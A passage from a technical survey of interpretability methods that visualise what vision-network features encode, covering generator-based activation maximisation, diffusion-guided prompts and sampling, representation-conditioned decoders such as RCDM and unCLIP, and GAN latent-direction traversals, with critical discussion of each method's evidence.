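Many researchers therefore recommend using both kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthesised images to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. This advice is sensible, but there is only weak evidence that the combination helps people. In the occlusion experiment, the group that saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. Every group with references saw nine images, so the synthetic images replaced photographs instead of adding to them. A test of nine photographs with and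 without extra synthetic images would be more informative.

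## Searching inside a generator instead of among pixels

When gradient ascent searches inside a frozen generator instead of among pixels, the generator replaces most of the penalties and random shifts. But it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the feature under study and which come from the generator.

### DGN-AM

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced one such method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation). They mostly studied CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier very similar to the better-known AlexNet. Its sixth layer, fc6, turns a photograph into a code of 4,096 values. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained a generator to turn such codes back into photographs. The training penalised differences from the original photograph, both in pixels and in the activations of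 an earlier CaffeNet layer. It also penalised images that a discriminator could tell from real photographs.

DGN-AM freezes this generator *G* and looks for the code *y* that maximises

f(G(y)) − 0.005 ‖y‖

where *f* is the activation of the chosen neuron and *‖y‖* is the length of the code.

The method also clips each value in the code to between 0 and 3*σ*, where *σ* is that value's standard deviation over a set of photographs. The generator was trained only on codes from photographs, so more extreme codes may produce meaningless images. Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping substantially improved the images.

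Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators for other layers. Codes from two convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, whereas codes from fc6 and the next layer produced coherent objects. They suggest the fragments repeat because a value in an early layer affects only a small patch, so the search has to adjust each patch separately and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. A value in fc6 can affect the whole image. Earlier layers are better for reconstructing a given photograph, however, because they keep more detail.

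The fc6 generator worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of places. The images were worse for InceptionV1 and worse still for ResNet50, perhaps because their architectures are less like CaffeNet's, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. A poor image may therefore reflect a mismatch between the generator and the network rather than the neuron itself. Even within CaffeNet, the method produced poor images of human and animal faces for hidden neurons.

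Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of steps, the step size and the weight of the length penalty by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. NIPS (2016) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer asked why more recognisable images should tell us more about what activates a neuron if recognisability is unrelated to activation. The reviewer gave the example of a grasshopper's auditory neuron, which responds most strongly to sounds nothing like those in the insect's natural environment. Another reviewer asked what the images add to the photographs that activate a neuron most, and found the images for intermediate layers as hard to interpret as older ones.

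Given the lack of correlation, a clear picture is no evidence of a strong response, so anyone using the method should also report the activation. The images may still activate their neurons.

### Separating the neuron's preference from the generator's

To find out how much of the picture comes from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of CaffeNet on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and half contained altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rejoining the quarters in random order for one network, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the photographs for the last. They then used the same generator as before to make images for neurons from both the ordinary and the altered classes.

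The images for neurons of altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network. Those for neurons of ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp textures. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the images closely reflect what the neurons have learned.

The experiment does show that the generator doesn't turn everything into an attractive photograph. The generator is unusually flexible. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study of the visual cortex that uses the same generator, notes that codes unlike those used in training can produce arbitrary shapes that resemble no particular object.

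But the test was easy to pass. Each network had to tell altered photographs from ordinary ones, so training pushed its neurons to respond to the arrangement, the colours or the blur. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to detect such changes, and a generator could still add things that the neuron ignores. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if the image for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it might draw the grass anyway. A sharper test would be to train a network on lawn mowers against random backgrounds and check whether the same generator still drew grass.

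For some classes, DGN-AM produced images of patches of fur instead of a whole dog, or of a school bus half out of the picture. In an experiment reported in the supplementary materials, Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes and moved every photograph with a standard view, such as a terrier standing up, into a new class for each. They then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes showed the standard view, but those for the old classes still didn't.

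Both classes in each pair contain ordinary photographs of the same kind of object, so the generator should be able to draw either. The difference between the images must then come mainly from the neurons. This difference also matches the training data. Only 2% of the school buses and 4% of the Irish terriers in ImageNet had a standard view, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings, both of which the method usually drew whole. As in the main test, though, Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye, and only for neurons in the last layer.

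The images also depended on how well the network had learned. When Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on 10% of the photographs, its accuracy on new photographs was 20.2% instead of 57.4%, and the images were worse, though still recognisable. If the generator had supplied the whole image, the images would have been equally good for both networks.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to produce the same image repeatedly. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced a close-up of one plant against a green background, even from different starting points. The nine training photographs that most activate the cardoon neuron are similar, but random photographs of cardoons vary much more.

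Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore replaced the search for one maximum with a way of drawing many samples. They wanted each image *x* to appear with a frequency proportional to

p(x) p(y | x)

Here *p(x)* is the probability of the image among real photographs, and *p(y | x)* is the classifier's probability that it belongs to class *y*. To get such samples, their method repeatedly updates the image:

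x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + noise

The *ε₁* term makes the image more like a typical photograph, the *ε₂* term makes the classifier more confident, and noise of size *ε₃* keeps the search from settling on one picture. Plain gradient ascent corresponds to *ε₁* = 0, *ε₂* = 1 and no noise. DGN-AM also uses gradient ascent without noise, but on codes instead of pixels, and it favours typical codes only by shrinking the code slightly at each step.

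Nobody knows *p(x)*, but the update needs only its gradient, and a denoising autoencoder can estimate that. Such a network learns to remove random noise with variance *σ²*. If it turns *x* into *R(x)*, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

Suppose *x* is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The gradient of the log-probability at *x* = 2 is −2/4 = −0.5. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 4/4.01, which moves 2 to about 1.995. Dividing this change of about −0.005 by the noise variance also gives about −0.5. A denoiser therefore moves its input towards more probable values, and the size of the correction indicates how steeply the log-probability rises.

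This worked poorly when applied directly to pixels. The autoencoder was a bad model of photographs, and the samples changed slowly. With an autoencoder for fc6 codes, the samples changed faster but were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues got much better results with an autoencoder in which the generator turns a code into an image and the first layers of AlexNet turn the image back into a code. The best version produced varied and often nearly photographic images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

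The classifier can also be replaced with a captioning network, so that the same method generates images to match a description. That makes it a good image generator, but the added variety changes what the pictures show about a classifier, because they cover more of the photographs it would assign to the class, including many that don't activate the class neuron especially strongly.

### Optimising a prompt for a diffusion model

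Diffusion models can produce a wider range of images than the fc6 generator, and many accept text prompts. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) used one of these to search among prompts. They object that DGN-AM can find only biases present in its generator's training data.

DiffExplainer places one or more adjustable vectors in the prompt where words would normally go. A frozen text encoder and a frozen diffusion model turn the prompt into an image, and the classifier's response to the image provides a gradient for adjusting the vectors. An ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds of denoising steps, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster kind that needs fewer than ten. They also start from new random noise at each step of the search so that the prompt doesn't depend on one noise pattern and stop working with others. Researchers can add fixed words, such as "the shape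 of", to examine a particular property.

The method can also look for spurious features, which a classifier relies on although they aren't part of the object. For each feature that matters most to a class, it draws ten images and measures how much of each image the object fills. If the average is too low, it labels the feature spurious. For example, the images that one classifier scored highest for "padlock" showed a wood pattern and no padlock.

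The adjustable vectors don't correspond to real words, so a person can't read the finished prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for readable prompts instead. It starts with fixed text that has gaps, and BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills them in. The search adjusts vectors placed in front of BERT's input, which changes the words BERT chooses. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, then draws an image from the completed prompt. The gradient passed back through this long chain was often too small to be useful, so *DEXTER* also trains BERT's output towards the words that have activated the target most so far. Another AI model then describes the images and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases.

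Prompts were compared by generating 100 images for each of 30 classes and counting how many activated the intended class. Half of the classes had features labelled spurious, and the other half had features that belonged to the object.

| Prompt | Spurious | Part of the object | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
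| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER's advantage is almost entirely in the classes with spurious features. For other classes, typing the class name works about as well, since a clear picture of an object usually activates the right class. This is a good sign for the method, because the class name wouldn't reveal a spurious feature. However, the results varied greatly from class to class, and DiffExplainer's low score comes from captions, so it may not reflect how well its optimised vectors work.

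In one study, 100 online participants compared the images with heat maps of where the classifier responded. They more often matched DEXTER's images by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, colour and texture. Searching among real words may therefore make it harder to show a texture that has no name. This should matter more for neurons in the middle of a network than for classes, which already have names.

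*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that prompt methods can reach only the images that some text vector makes the diffusion model draw, which may not include images of a fine-grained or mixed feature. The paper also objects to raising a class score together with a feature's activation, as DiffExplainer does when it looks for spurious features, because the images then partly show the class. In one demonstration, the images changed greatly as their match to a fixed text prompt rose from 4 to 41, even though the activation of an SAE feature stayed between about 16 and 18.

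### Guiding the denoising steps

The search can also steer the diffusion model during sampling instead of changing the prompt. At each denoising step, the model's estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the finished image. The network under study can process that estimate, and the gradient of its response shows how to change the next step.

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) used this for feature inversion in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*. They minimised the squared distance between the generated image's features and a given set of features. Stable Diffusion removes noise over as many as 1,000 steps. The first few determine the overall layout, so the method repeats each of the first five 1,000 times. One image takes almost two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

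They tested the method using the features of 200 photographs as targets. For a CLIP image encoder, every generated image matched its target features more closely than the nearest other photograph in a large dataset did. In a repeat run, the mean squared distance was 0.06 for targets from one dataset and 0.09 for targets from another, compared with 1.30 and 1.24 for the nearest photographs. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 8.6, compared with 70.7 for the nearest photograph and 277 for a diffusion model trained to generate images directly from the features, without a search.

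A generated image could have features close to those of the original photograph without looking much like it. Three graduate students scored each image from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the original). The mean score for CLIP was about 2.5, and 17.1% of the scores for ResNet-50 were 1. One generated image had features very close to those of a photograph of a grey fox, but nobody could recognise a fox in it.

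Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such failures reveal weaknesses in the encoder, which gives nearly the same features to a fox and to something that isn't recognisable as one. The encoder does have this weakness, but that doesn't show that it represents foxes poorly in ordinary photographs. A search that minimises distance may find rare images that match for the wrong reasons, much as gradient ascent on pixels does. Using a generator makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it.

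They also ran the method on caption features from CLIP's text encoder. The resulting images looked completely different from the photographs that the captions described, and their features were far from the targets, even though CLIP is trained to bring matching images and captions together in one space. Rescaling the caption features to the typical length of image features helped only a little. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images lie near the captions in this space. If so, the remaining distance to the target is more informative than the picture, which shows only the closest match the search could find.

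### The tilted distribution and EnergyDPS

Guided diffusion can also raise the activation of a single feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 preprint, starts from the question of which images such a method ought to draw. Its answer is the tilted distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(b s(x))

Here *p(x)* is again the probability of an image among photographs, *s(x)* is the feature's activation, and *b* controls how strongly the activation matters. The symbol ∝ means the values are then rescaled to add up to 1. Plug and Play Generative Networks uses the special case where *s(x)* is the logarithm of the class probability and *b* is 1.

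Suppose there are only three kinds of photograph, and a feature responds to wings. Landscapes make up 90% of photographs and produce an activation of 0, distant birds make up 9% and produce 1, and close-ups of wings make up 1% and produce 3. With *b* = 1, the formula multiplies these shares by *e*⁰ = 1, *e*¹ = 2.7 and *e*³ = 20.1. That gives 0.90, 0.24 and 0.20, which become 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 after rescaling to sum to 1.

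| | Activation | All photographs (b = 0) | b = 1 | b = 3 | Only activations of 1 or more | b = 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landscapes | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Distant birds | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Close-ups of wings | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Mean activation | | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.92 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

As *b* grows, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest activation, so ordinary maximisation is its extreme case. Of all distributions with a given mean activation, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of photographs, where a divergence of 0 means the two are identical. In the last two columns, keeping only photographs above a threshold gives a mean activation of 1.2 and a divergence of 2.30, while tilting with *b* = 1.39 gives the same mean with a divergence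 of 1.02.

The example also shows a drawback, because nearly half of the images at *b* = 1.39 are landscapes that don't activate the feature. They keep the distribution close to photographs but show a viewer nothing about wings. A larger *b* removes them, but also removes much of the difference between this method and choosing the most activating images.

The paper introduces EnergyDPS, which samples from the tilted distribution by guiding each denoising step towards a higher activation of the feature. It needs no prompt or additional training of the diffusion model.

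The experiments used 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision foundation model, obtained with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. The paper compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, tuning all three so that their images activated the features about equally, at roughly the level of the four best ImageNet photographs. It then measured image quality with two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, the paper's table lists 6.78 for EnergyDPS, 6.75 for DiffExplainer and 4.49 for MACO, although the text describes MACO as the close rival.

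Four people and two AI models also described what each set of four images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS.

Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than most, because no method can win by drawing attractive pictures that hardly activate the feature. But the ratings measure whether the images share a clear theme, not whether the theme is correct. If a feature responds to a curved edge, a diffusion model may draw the edge as part of a heart every time, and the raters would agree on "hearts". Nobody tested whether the images help people predict how the feature responds to new photographs. The paper acknowledges that favouring natural images may bias the pictures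 towards plausible things and hide unnatural patterns that the model uses. EnergyDPS is also slower than gradient ascent on pixels and needs more memory.

### Preferred images for real neurons

Neuroscientists have used the fc6 generator to find images that excite neurons in the visual cortex. They can't compute a gradient through a brain, so they show an animal a batch of images, use a genetic algorithm to produce new codes from the codes of the images that drew the strongest responses, and repeat. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019, and *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested the method more extensively on the units of artificial networks. These images come with a measured response, unlike reconstructions of what a person saw, which can contain details that the brain data don't support. One preferred image may still be a poor guide to a neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns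 dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A generator isn't essential. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used gradient ascent without one on a model that predicts human brain activity, then showed the images to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five target regions responded most to the images made for them, but the difference was significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make preferred images with a VAE and a diffusion model, without a separate search for each image, but they estimate the brain's response with another model instead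 of measuring it.

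## Decoders trained to turn a representation back into images

A decoder trained for one encoder makes the search unnecessary. It converts an activation vector into an image in a single pass, so nearly all the computing happens during training.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder network for each layer of CaffeNet. They ran ImageNet photographs through CaffeNet, keeping its weights fixed, and trained each decoder to predict the photographs from its layer's output. A trained decoder took about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 6 seconds for an earlier method that used gradients to search for an image with matching features.

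Pictures decoded from the convolutional layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from higher layers were blurred, but even the 1,000 class scores preserved colours and the rough position of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the colour of a red apple to green and then to blue, and the picture decoded from the class scores had the right colour each time. The decoder relied mainly on the small scores. Setting the five largest to zero did little harm to the picture, whereas keeping only those five lost most of the information.

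A frozen decoder also accepts vectors that no photograph produced. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it vectors partway between those of two photographs, the decoder for the last convolutional layer overlaid the two images, while the decoder for fc6 gradually changed one into the other. When they drew each value of a vector at random from its usual range, the decoders for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic pictures. The decoders had learned what photographs generally look like, so a realistic picture is no evidence that a photograph would produce the vector behind it.

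In another experiment, they let CaffeNet's weights change along with the decoder's. The pictures decoded from higher layers became much more accurate, but the encoder was no longer the one they wanted to study. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that learns to represent and generate images at the same time. If the generator's errors could change the encoder, they would push the embedding (the vector the encoder produces) towards a complete record of the image, so the model blocks that training signal.

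### Why some decoders blur and others choose

Suppose an encoder ignores colour, and half of the balls that produce a certain vector are red and half are blue. In RGB values, red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). A decoder that always draws red has a squared error of 0 for red balls and 2 for blue ones, so its average error is 1. A decoder that draws purple, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has an error of 0.5 every time. Training on squared error therefore produces purple balls, although no ball in the data is purple.

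In general, the best picture by squared error is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the vector:

D(h) = E[x | h]

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. It is sharp where the vector determines the image and blurred where it doesn't. But a person can't easily tell from an average what the alternatives were. A purple ball, for example, could be an average of other colours or the ball's actual colour.

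In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) added two terms to the squared error to get sharper pictures. One is based on activations in a comparison network and the other on a discriminator. Both terms were also used for the DGN-AM generator.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also re-encoded the decoded pictures and measured how far the new features were from the original ones, an early form of the re-encoding test. The table shows these distances for fc6 as percentages of the average distance between two different photographs.

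| Method | Error in the image | Error in the features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search for matching features | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on squared error only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained with all three terms | 55% | 48% |

The blurred pictures are closest to the photographs pixel by pixel, but the encoder gives them very different features. The gradient search produces images whose features are close to those of the photographs but whose pixels are not. Part of the third decoder's advantage in features comes from using the encoder's fifth layer as its comparison network. With a comparison network trained on video instead, the feature error was 57%, still well below 79%.

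The sharper decoder is still deterministic, so it draws only one picture for each vector. With the colour-blind encoder, it might draw every ball red, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the vector contains the colour. Feeding random noise into the decoder along with the vector doesn't solve this. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the training data contain only one photograph per vector, so training doesn't reward the decoder for drawing varied pictures from the same vector.

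A diffusion model can draw red half the time and blue half the time, even though its training also uses squared error. Let red be 1 and blue be −1, and suppose the noisy image has a value of 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best guess for the original is 0.1, close to purple. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the best guess is 0.92, nearly red. Early in denoising, the model's guess is close to the average. As the noise shrinks, small random differences push the image towards one colour or the other. Different starting noise gives different balls, and each looks real.

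### The representation-conditioned diffusion model

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) used a diffusion model to study self-supervised encoders. Such encoders are trained without labels, typically to give similar vectors to differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph. Most were ResNet50s, which represent a photograph as 2,048 values, each averaged over all positions in the last grid.

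The representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) first reduces these values to a vector of 512 numbers. It uses this vector to set the scale and offset of the channels in normalisation layers throughout the diffusion model, so the vector affects every denoising step. RCDM uses no class labels, and no gradient from the encoder guides the sampling. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate RCDM for each representation. They also tried adding the vector to the signal that encodes how much noise remains, and saw no difference in the results.

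To check the generated images, they took photographs that RCDM had not seen in training, generated images from the photographs' representations, and passed these images back through the encoder. For each generated image, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their representations were to that of the generated image. A rank of 1 means that the original photograph was the closest.

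| Encoder | Mean rank of the original |
| --- | --- |
| DINO | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 |
| SwAV | 1.01 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 |
| Supervised ResNet50 | 5.65 |

(The first four are self-supervised.) This is strong evidence that the generated images match the self-supervised encoders' representations. The supervised result is harder to interpret because a rank depends on how crowded the space is as well as on the decoder's accuracy. Training with labels pulls photographs of the same class together, so a small error can put several other photographs ahead of the original. Bordes and colleagues give much the same explanation.

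For DINO and SimCLR, they also compared distances directly for example photographs. The generated images were closer to the original representation than any photograph in the training set was.

### What stays constant and what varies

Bordes and colleagues generate many images from one representation and infer that it encodes the aspects that stay the same across those images, but not the aspects that vary.

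The rule works for the red and blue balls if there are enough samples. Seven samples will all have the same colour by chance once in 64 attempts, but three samples will once in four. Bordes and colleagues show seven samples per representation in one comparison and three in another.

The rule is less reliable when one alternative is much more common than the others. A perfect sampling decoder draws matching photographs in proportion to how often they occur in its training data. If 90% of the balls are red, there is a 48% chance that all seven samples will be red, even though the encoder ignores colour. The re-encoding test can't reveal the mistake, because a red ball and a blue ball produce the same vector and both pass.

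Dosovitskiy and Brox found a real example in 2015. They trained decoders on hand-designed features computed from greyscale photographs. The decoders still often gave grass, trees, sky and sea the right colours, because they had learned which colours such things usually have. A sampling decoder could make the grass green in every sample, and anyone applying the rule would wrongly conclude that the features encode green.

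A better test is to change that aspect of the photograph to something unusual, which the decoder couldn't predict from the rest of the image, and check whether the samples change with it. The blue apple passes this test, since a decoder relying only on the usual colour of apples would not have drawn it blue.

Variation can also come from the decoder. When Bordes and colleagues gave DINO the coloured masks that label the parts of a street scene, an RCDM trained on ImageNet reproduced the masks badly. They then trained a second RCDM on such masks, using the same DINO encoder, and it reproduced them almost exactly. The representation therefore already contained the information, but the first decoder could not draw it.

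### What the samples showed about encoders

Researchers usually train a self-supervised encoder with a small extra network, called the projector, on top of the main network, called the backbone. They compute the training loss from the projector's output, then usually discard the projector and use the backbone. Simple classifiers were about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when trained on the backbone's output than on the projector's.

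The samples suggest why, since images generated from a backbone representation kept the animal's pose and size, while those from a projector varied much more and sometimes changed class. Bordes and colleagues concluded that the network's tendency to ignore changes to a photograph comes mostly from the projector. Barlow Twins was a partial exception, because its projector and backbone gave similar results. Its projector has 8,192 outputs, whereas DINO's has 256, so output size may matter too.

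They also changed the photographs before encoding them, which is the stronger test. Samples from the DINO and SimCLR backbones reflected changes in object size, background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour. This is good evidence against the common belief that self-supervised backbones are invariant to the changes used in their training. The samples did not reflect vertical shifts, but the averaging over positions in any ResNet50 would largely remove these.

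The supervised ResNet50 also retained size and colour, but its samples varied much more in the background and the object's details. This fits its training, because a network trained only to classify the object can often ignore the rest of the scene.

The encoders also differed on adversarial images. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that a classifier would label it a lion. The attack computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down. RCDM generated a lion with the supervised encoder even when the alteration was barely visible, but still generated dogs with the self-supervised encoders until the alteration was obvious.

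This suggests that the attack changed the supervised representation more, but the evidence is only a few examples from a single-step attack. A stronger attack might have changed the self-supervised representations as well. RCDM was also trained only on representations of ordinary photographs, so it could draw an ordinary dog from a slightly abnormal vector and hide part of the attack's effect.

Bordes and colleagues compared samples decoded from the representations that a supervised ResNet50, a DINO ResNet50 and a ResNet50 with random weights produced for a satellite photograph of Earth. The random network is a useful baseline because its output still depends on the image, and a decoder can learn to use whatever information survives. If a decoder can recover a colour or a rough layout from the random network's output, recovering it from a trained encoder doesn't show what training added.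 But they compared the samples only by eye, so the size of the difference is unclear.

They also followed one encoder through its training. After one pass through the data, the representation of a parrot produced vehicles in similar colours, and after five passes the shapes were better defined. Another encoder was trained on photographs that had been cropped but not changed in colour. A classifier built on it was 95% accurate on training photographs but only about 20% on new ones. Samples for a guitar matched its colours but not its shape, which suggests that the encoder had relied on colour and texture.

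### unCLIP, the decoder of DALL-E 2

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, the system behind OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. One part turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and a diffusion decoder turns the embedding into a picture. The decoder can also start from the embedding of a real photograph, so researchers can use it to study CLIP.

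Ramesh and colleagues describe a photograph with two vectors. The CLIP embedding contains what CLIP represents about the image, and the decoder's starting noise contains everything else needed to rebuild it. They find this noise by running the denoising process backwards. The decoder reproduces the photograph if no further randomness is added, and produces variations of it if more is added. They interpret the variations using the same rule as Bordes and colleagues.

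They also used principal component analysis to find which parts of the embedding matter for which details. The embedding has 1,024 values, but 319 components are enough to reconstruct it with an average error below 1%. They decoded the embedding with between 20 and 320 components, using the same random seed each time. With few components, the pictures preserved only the general kind of scene. The pictures decoded from one photograph showed food and perhaps a container at first, and became recognisable as tomatoes and a bottle only when later components were added.

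Every picture in such a series is complete and detailed, even the one made from 20 components, so the decoder and the seed must supply many of that picture's details. Using several seeds for each number of components would show which details the embedding determines, whereas a single seed can only show when the picture changes.

A classifier can mislabel an object even when its representation still contains information about that object. For a picture of an apple with a label reading "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, yet the decoder kept drawing apples and never drew an iPod. These results are compatible because CLIP's probabilities measure which of a few captions fits the embedding best, while the decoder draws images likely to have that embedding, such as apples with labels.

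Other failures are harder to attribute to either the encoder or the decoder. unCLIP often mixes up attributes, such as by swapping the colours of two objects. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the CLIP embedding doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, but the decoder could also be at fault. Re-encoding the swapped picture would help identify the cause. If its embedding is nearly the same as the original's, CLIP hardly distinguishes the two pictures. If the embeddings differ clearly, the decoder has failed to use information it received.

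The decoder also uses guidance, which strengthens the embedding's influence at each denoising step. Guidance generally makes images look better but less varied, so an aspect of the image can look constant across samples even when the representation doesn't fix it. Ramesh and colleagues found that stronger guidance reduced variety much less in unCLIP than in GLIDE, an earlier model that works from captions. Still, anyone who applies the rule should report how much guidance the decoder used.

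### InversionView and language models

The same approach works for text. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to generate texts that could have produced a given activation vector in a language model. They passed each text back through the model and accepted it only if its activation vector was within a chosen distance of the original. In one test, a small model counted how often a letter occurred in a string. At one point in the model, the accepted strings all contained the letter "g" three times. At a later point, the count was still three but the letter could vary, so the model had kept the count and largely dropped the letter. Huang and colleagues confirmed the route this information took by replacing activations inside the model. The distance check ensures that every accepted text matches, but the decoder may miss other kinds of text that also match.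 If it never generated strings with other letters, for example, the vector would seem to contain more information than it does. To check for such gaps, they listed every possible input in one case and wrote counterexamples by hand in others. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined only some of its components.

### Newer decoders

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, use reconstruction to rank encoders by how much image information they retain. They compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related encoder families trained on images and text with different objectives. Encoders trained partly on image-based tasks kept significantly more information than those trained only to match images with captions. Allakhverdov and colleagues also found that rotating the feature vectors changed the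 colours of the decoded pictures predictably. A lower-ranked encoder may still be better for some purposes, since a classifier may benefit from discarding the background.

RCDM and unCLIP compress a photograph into one vector. *FeatInv* (Neukirch and Vielhaben, 2025) instead gives a pretrained diffusion model the whole grid of activation vectors, so the decoder also receives information about where things are. The paper applies this method to ResNet50 and two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, and uses it to show the effect of steering a representation towards a concept.

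In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained decoders for DINO representations of churches and faces. When they added random noise to a representation, the content of the picture changed but its quality remained good. This is useful for generating images, but picture quality therefore can't be used to detect when a vector has moved away from those of real photographs.

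Karthikeyan and colleagues also tried to make a face bald by adding the average representation of bald faces, but this could change a woman into a man. Most of the bald people in the dataset were men, so the average contained maleness as well as baldness. The decoder may have drawn the altered vector quite accurately, and the mistake may have been in the vector they added.

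## Moving along directions inside a generative model

When the network under study is itself a generator, researchers don't need to train a decoder, because the network already turns its internal vectors into images. They can change a vector and look at the resulting image. Choosing the change is the difficult part, as the attempt to make a face bald by adding an average of bald faces showed.

The basic experiment is a traversal. Take a latent vector *z* and a direction *v*, and draw

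G(z + a v)

for a series of values of *a*, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The middle image is the original, and the viewer looks for whatever changes along the row, such as a head turning from left to right. One row shows the effect on one starting image, so it takes several rows to see whether the direction does the same thing elsewhere.

### Directions along which the samples vary most

Moving in a random direction usually changes many things in the image at once. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA) to find better directions. They mostly studied StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, two GANs that turn the random vector *z* into a second vector *w* of 512 values and feed *w* into every layer. They computed *w* for a million random values of *z* and used the principal components of the resulting vectors as directions. BigGAN, another GAN, has no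 *w*, so they applied PCA to the activations of its first layer, then used linear regression to find the change in *z* that corresponds to each component.

An experiment with a StyleGAN2 trained on cats shows that a component's position in the order indicates what kind of change it controls. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same while its appearance varied. Randomising only the first eight changed the pose and camera angle but left the appearance roughly the same. When they used eight random directions instead of the components, fixing those directions left almost everything free to change, and randomising them changed almost nothing. In every model they examined, large changes of layout or viewpoint occurred only in about the first 20 components.

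A component can still mix several properties, since PCA chooses directions only by how much the vectors vary along them. The second component for faces turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers turned the head with less change to other properties. Härkönen and colleagues found such combinations of components and layers by moving sliders, and named them by eye.

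Some of the mixing probably comes from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets. The effect of other edits depended on the starting image. A "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and a direction that made BigGAN's images bluer could mean winter for one class and night for another.

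The usable range of *a* also varies between components. The first ten or so components worked up to about two standard deviations from the original, and beyond that the images became unrealistic. A later component, which controlled the roundness of the face, could work up to 20.

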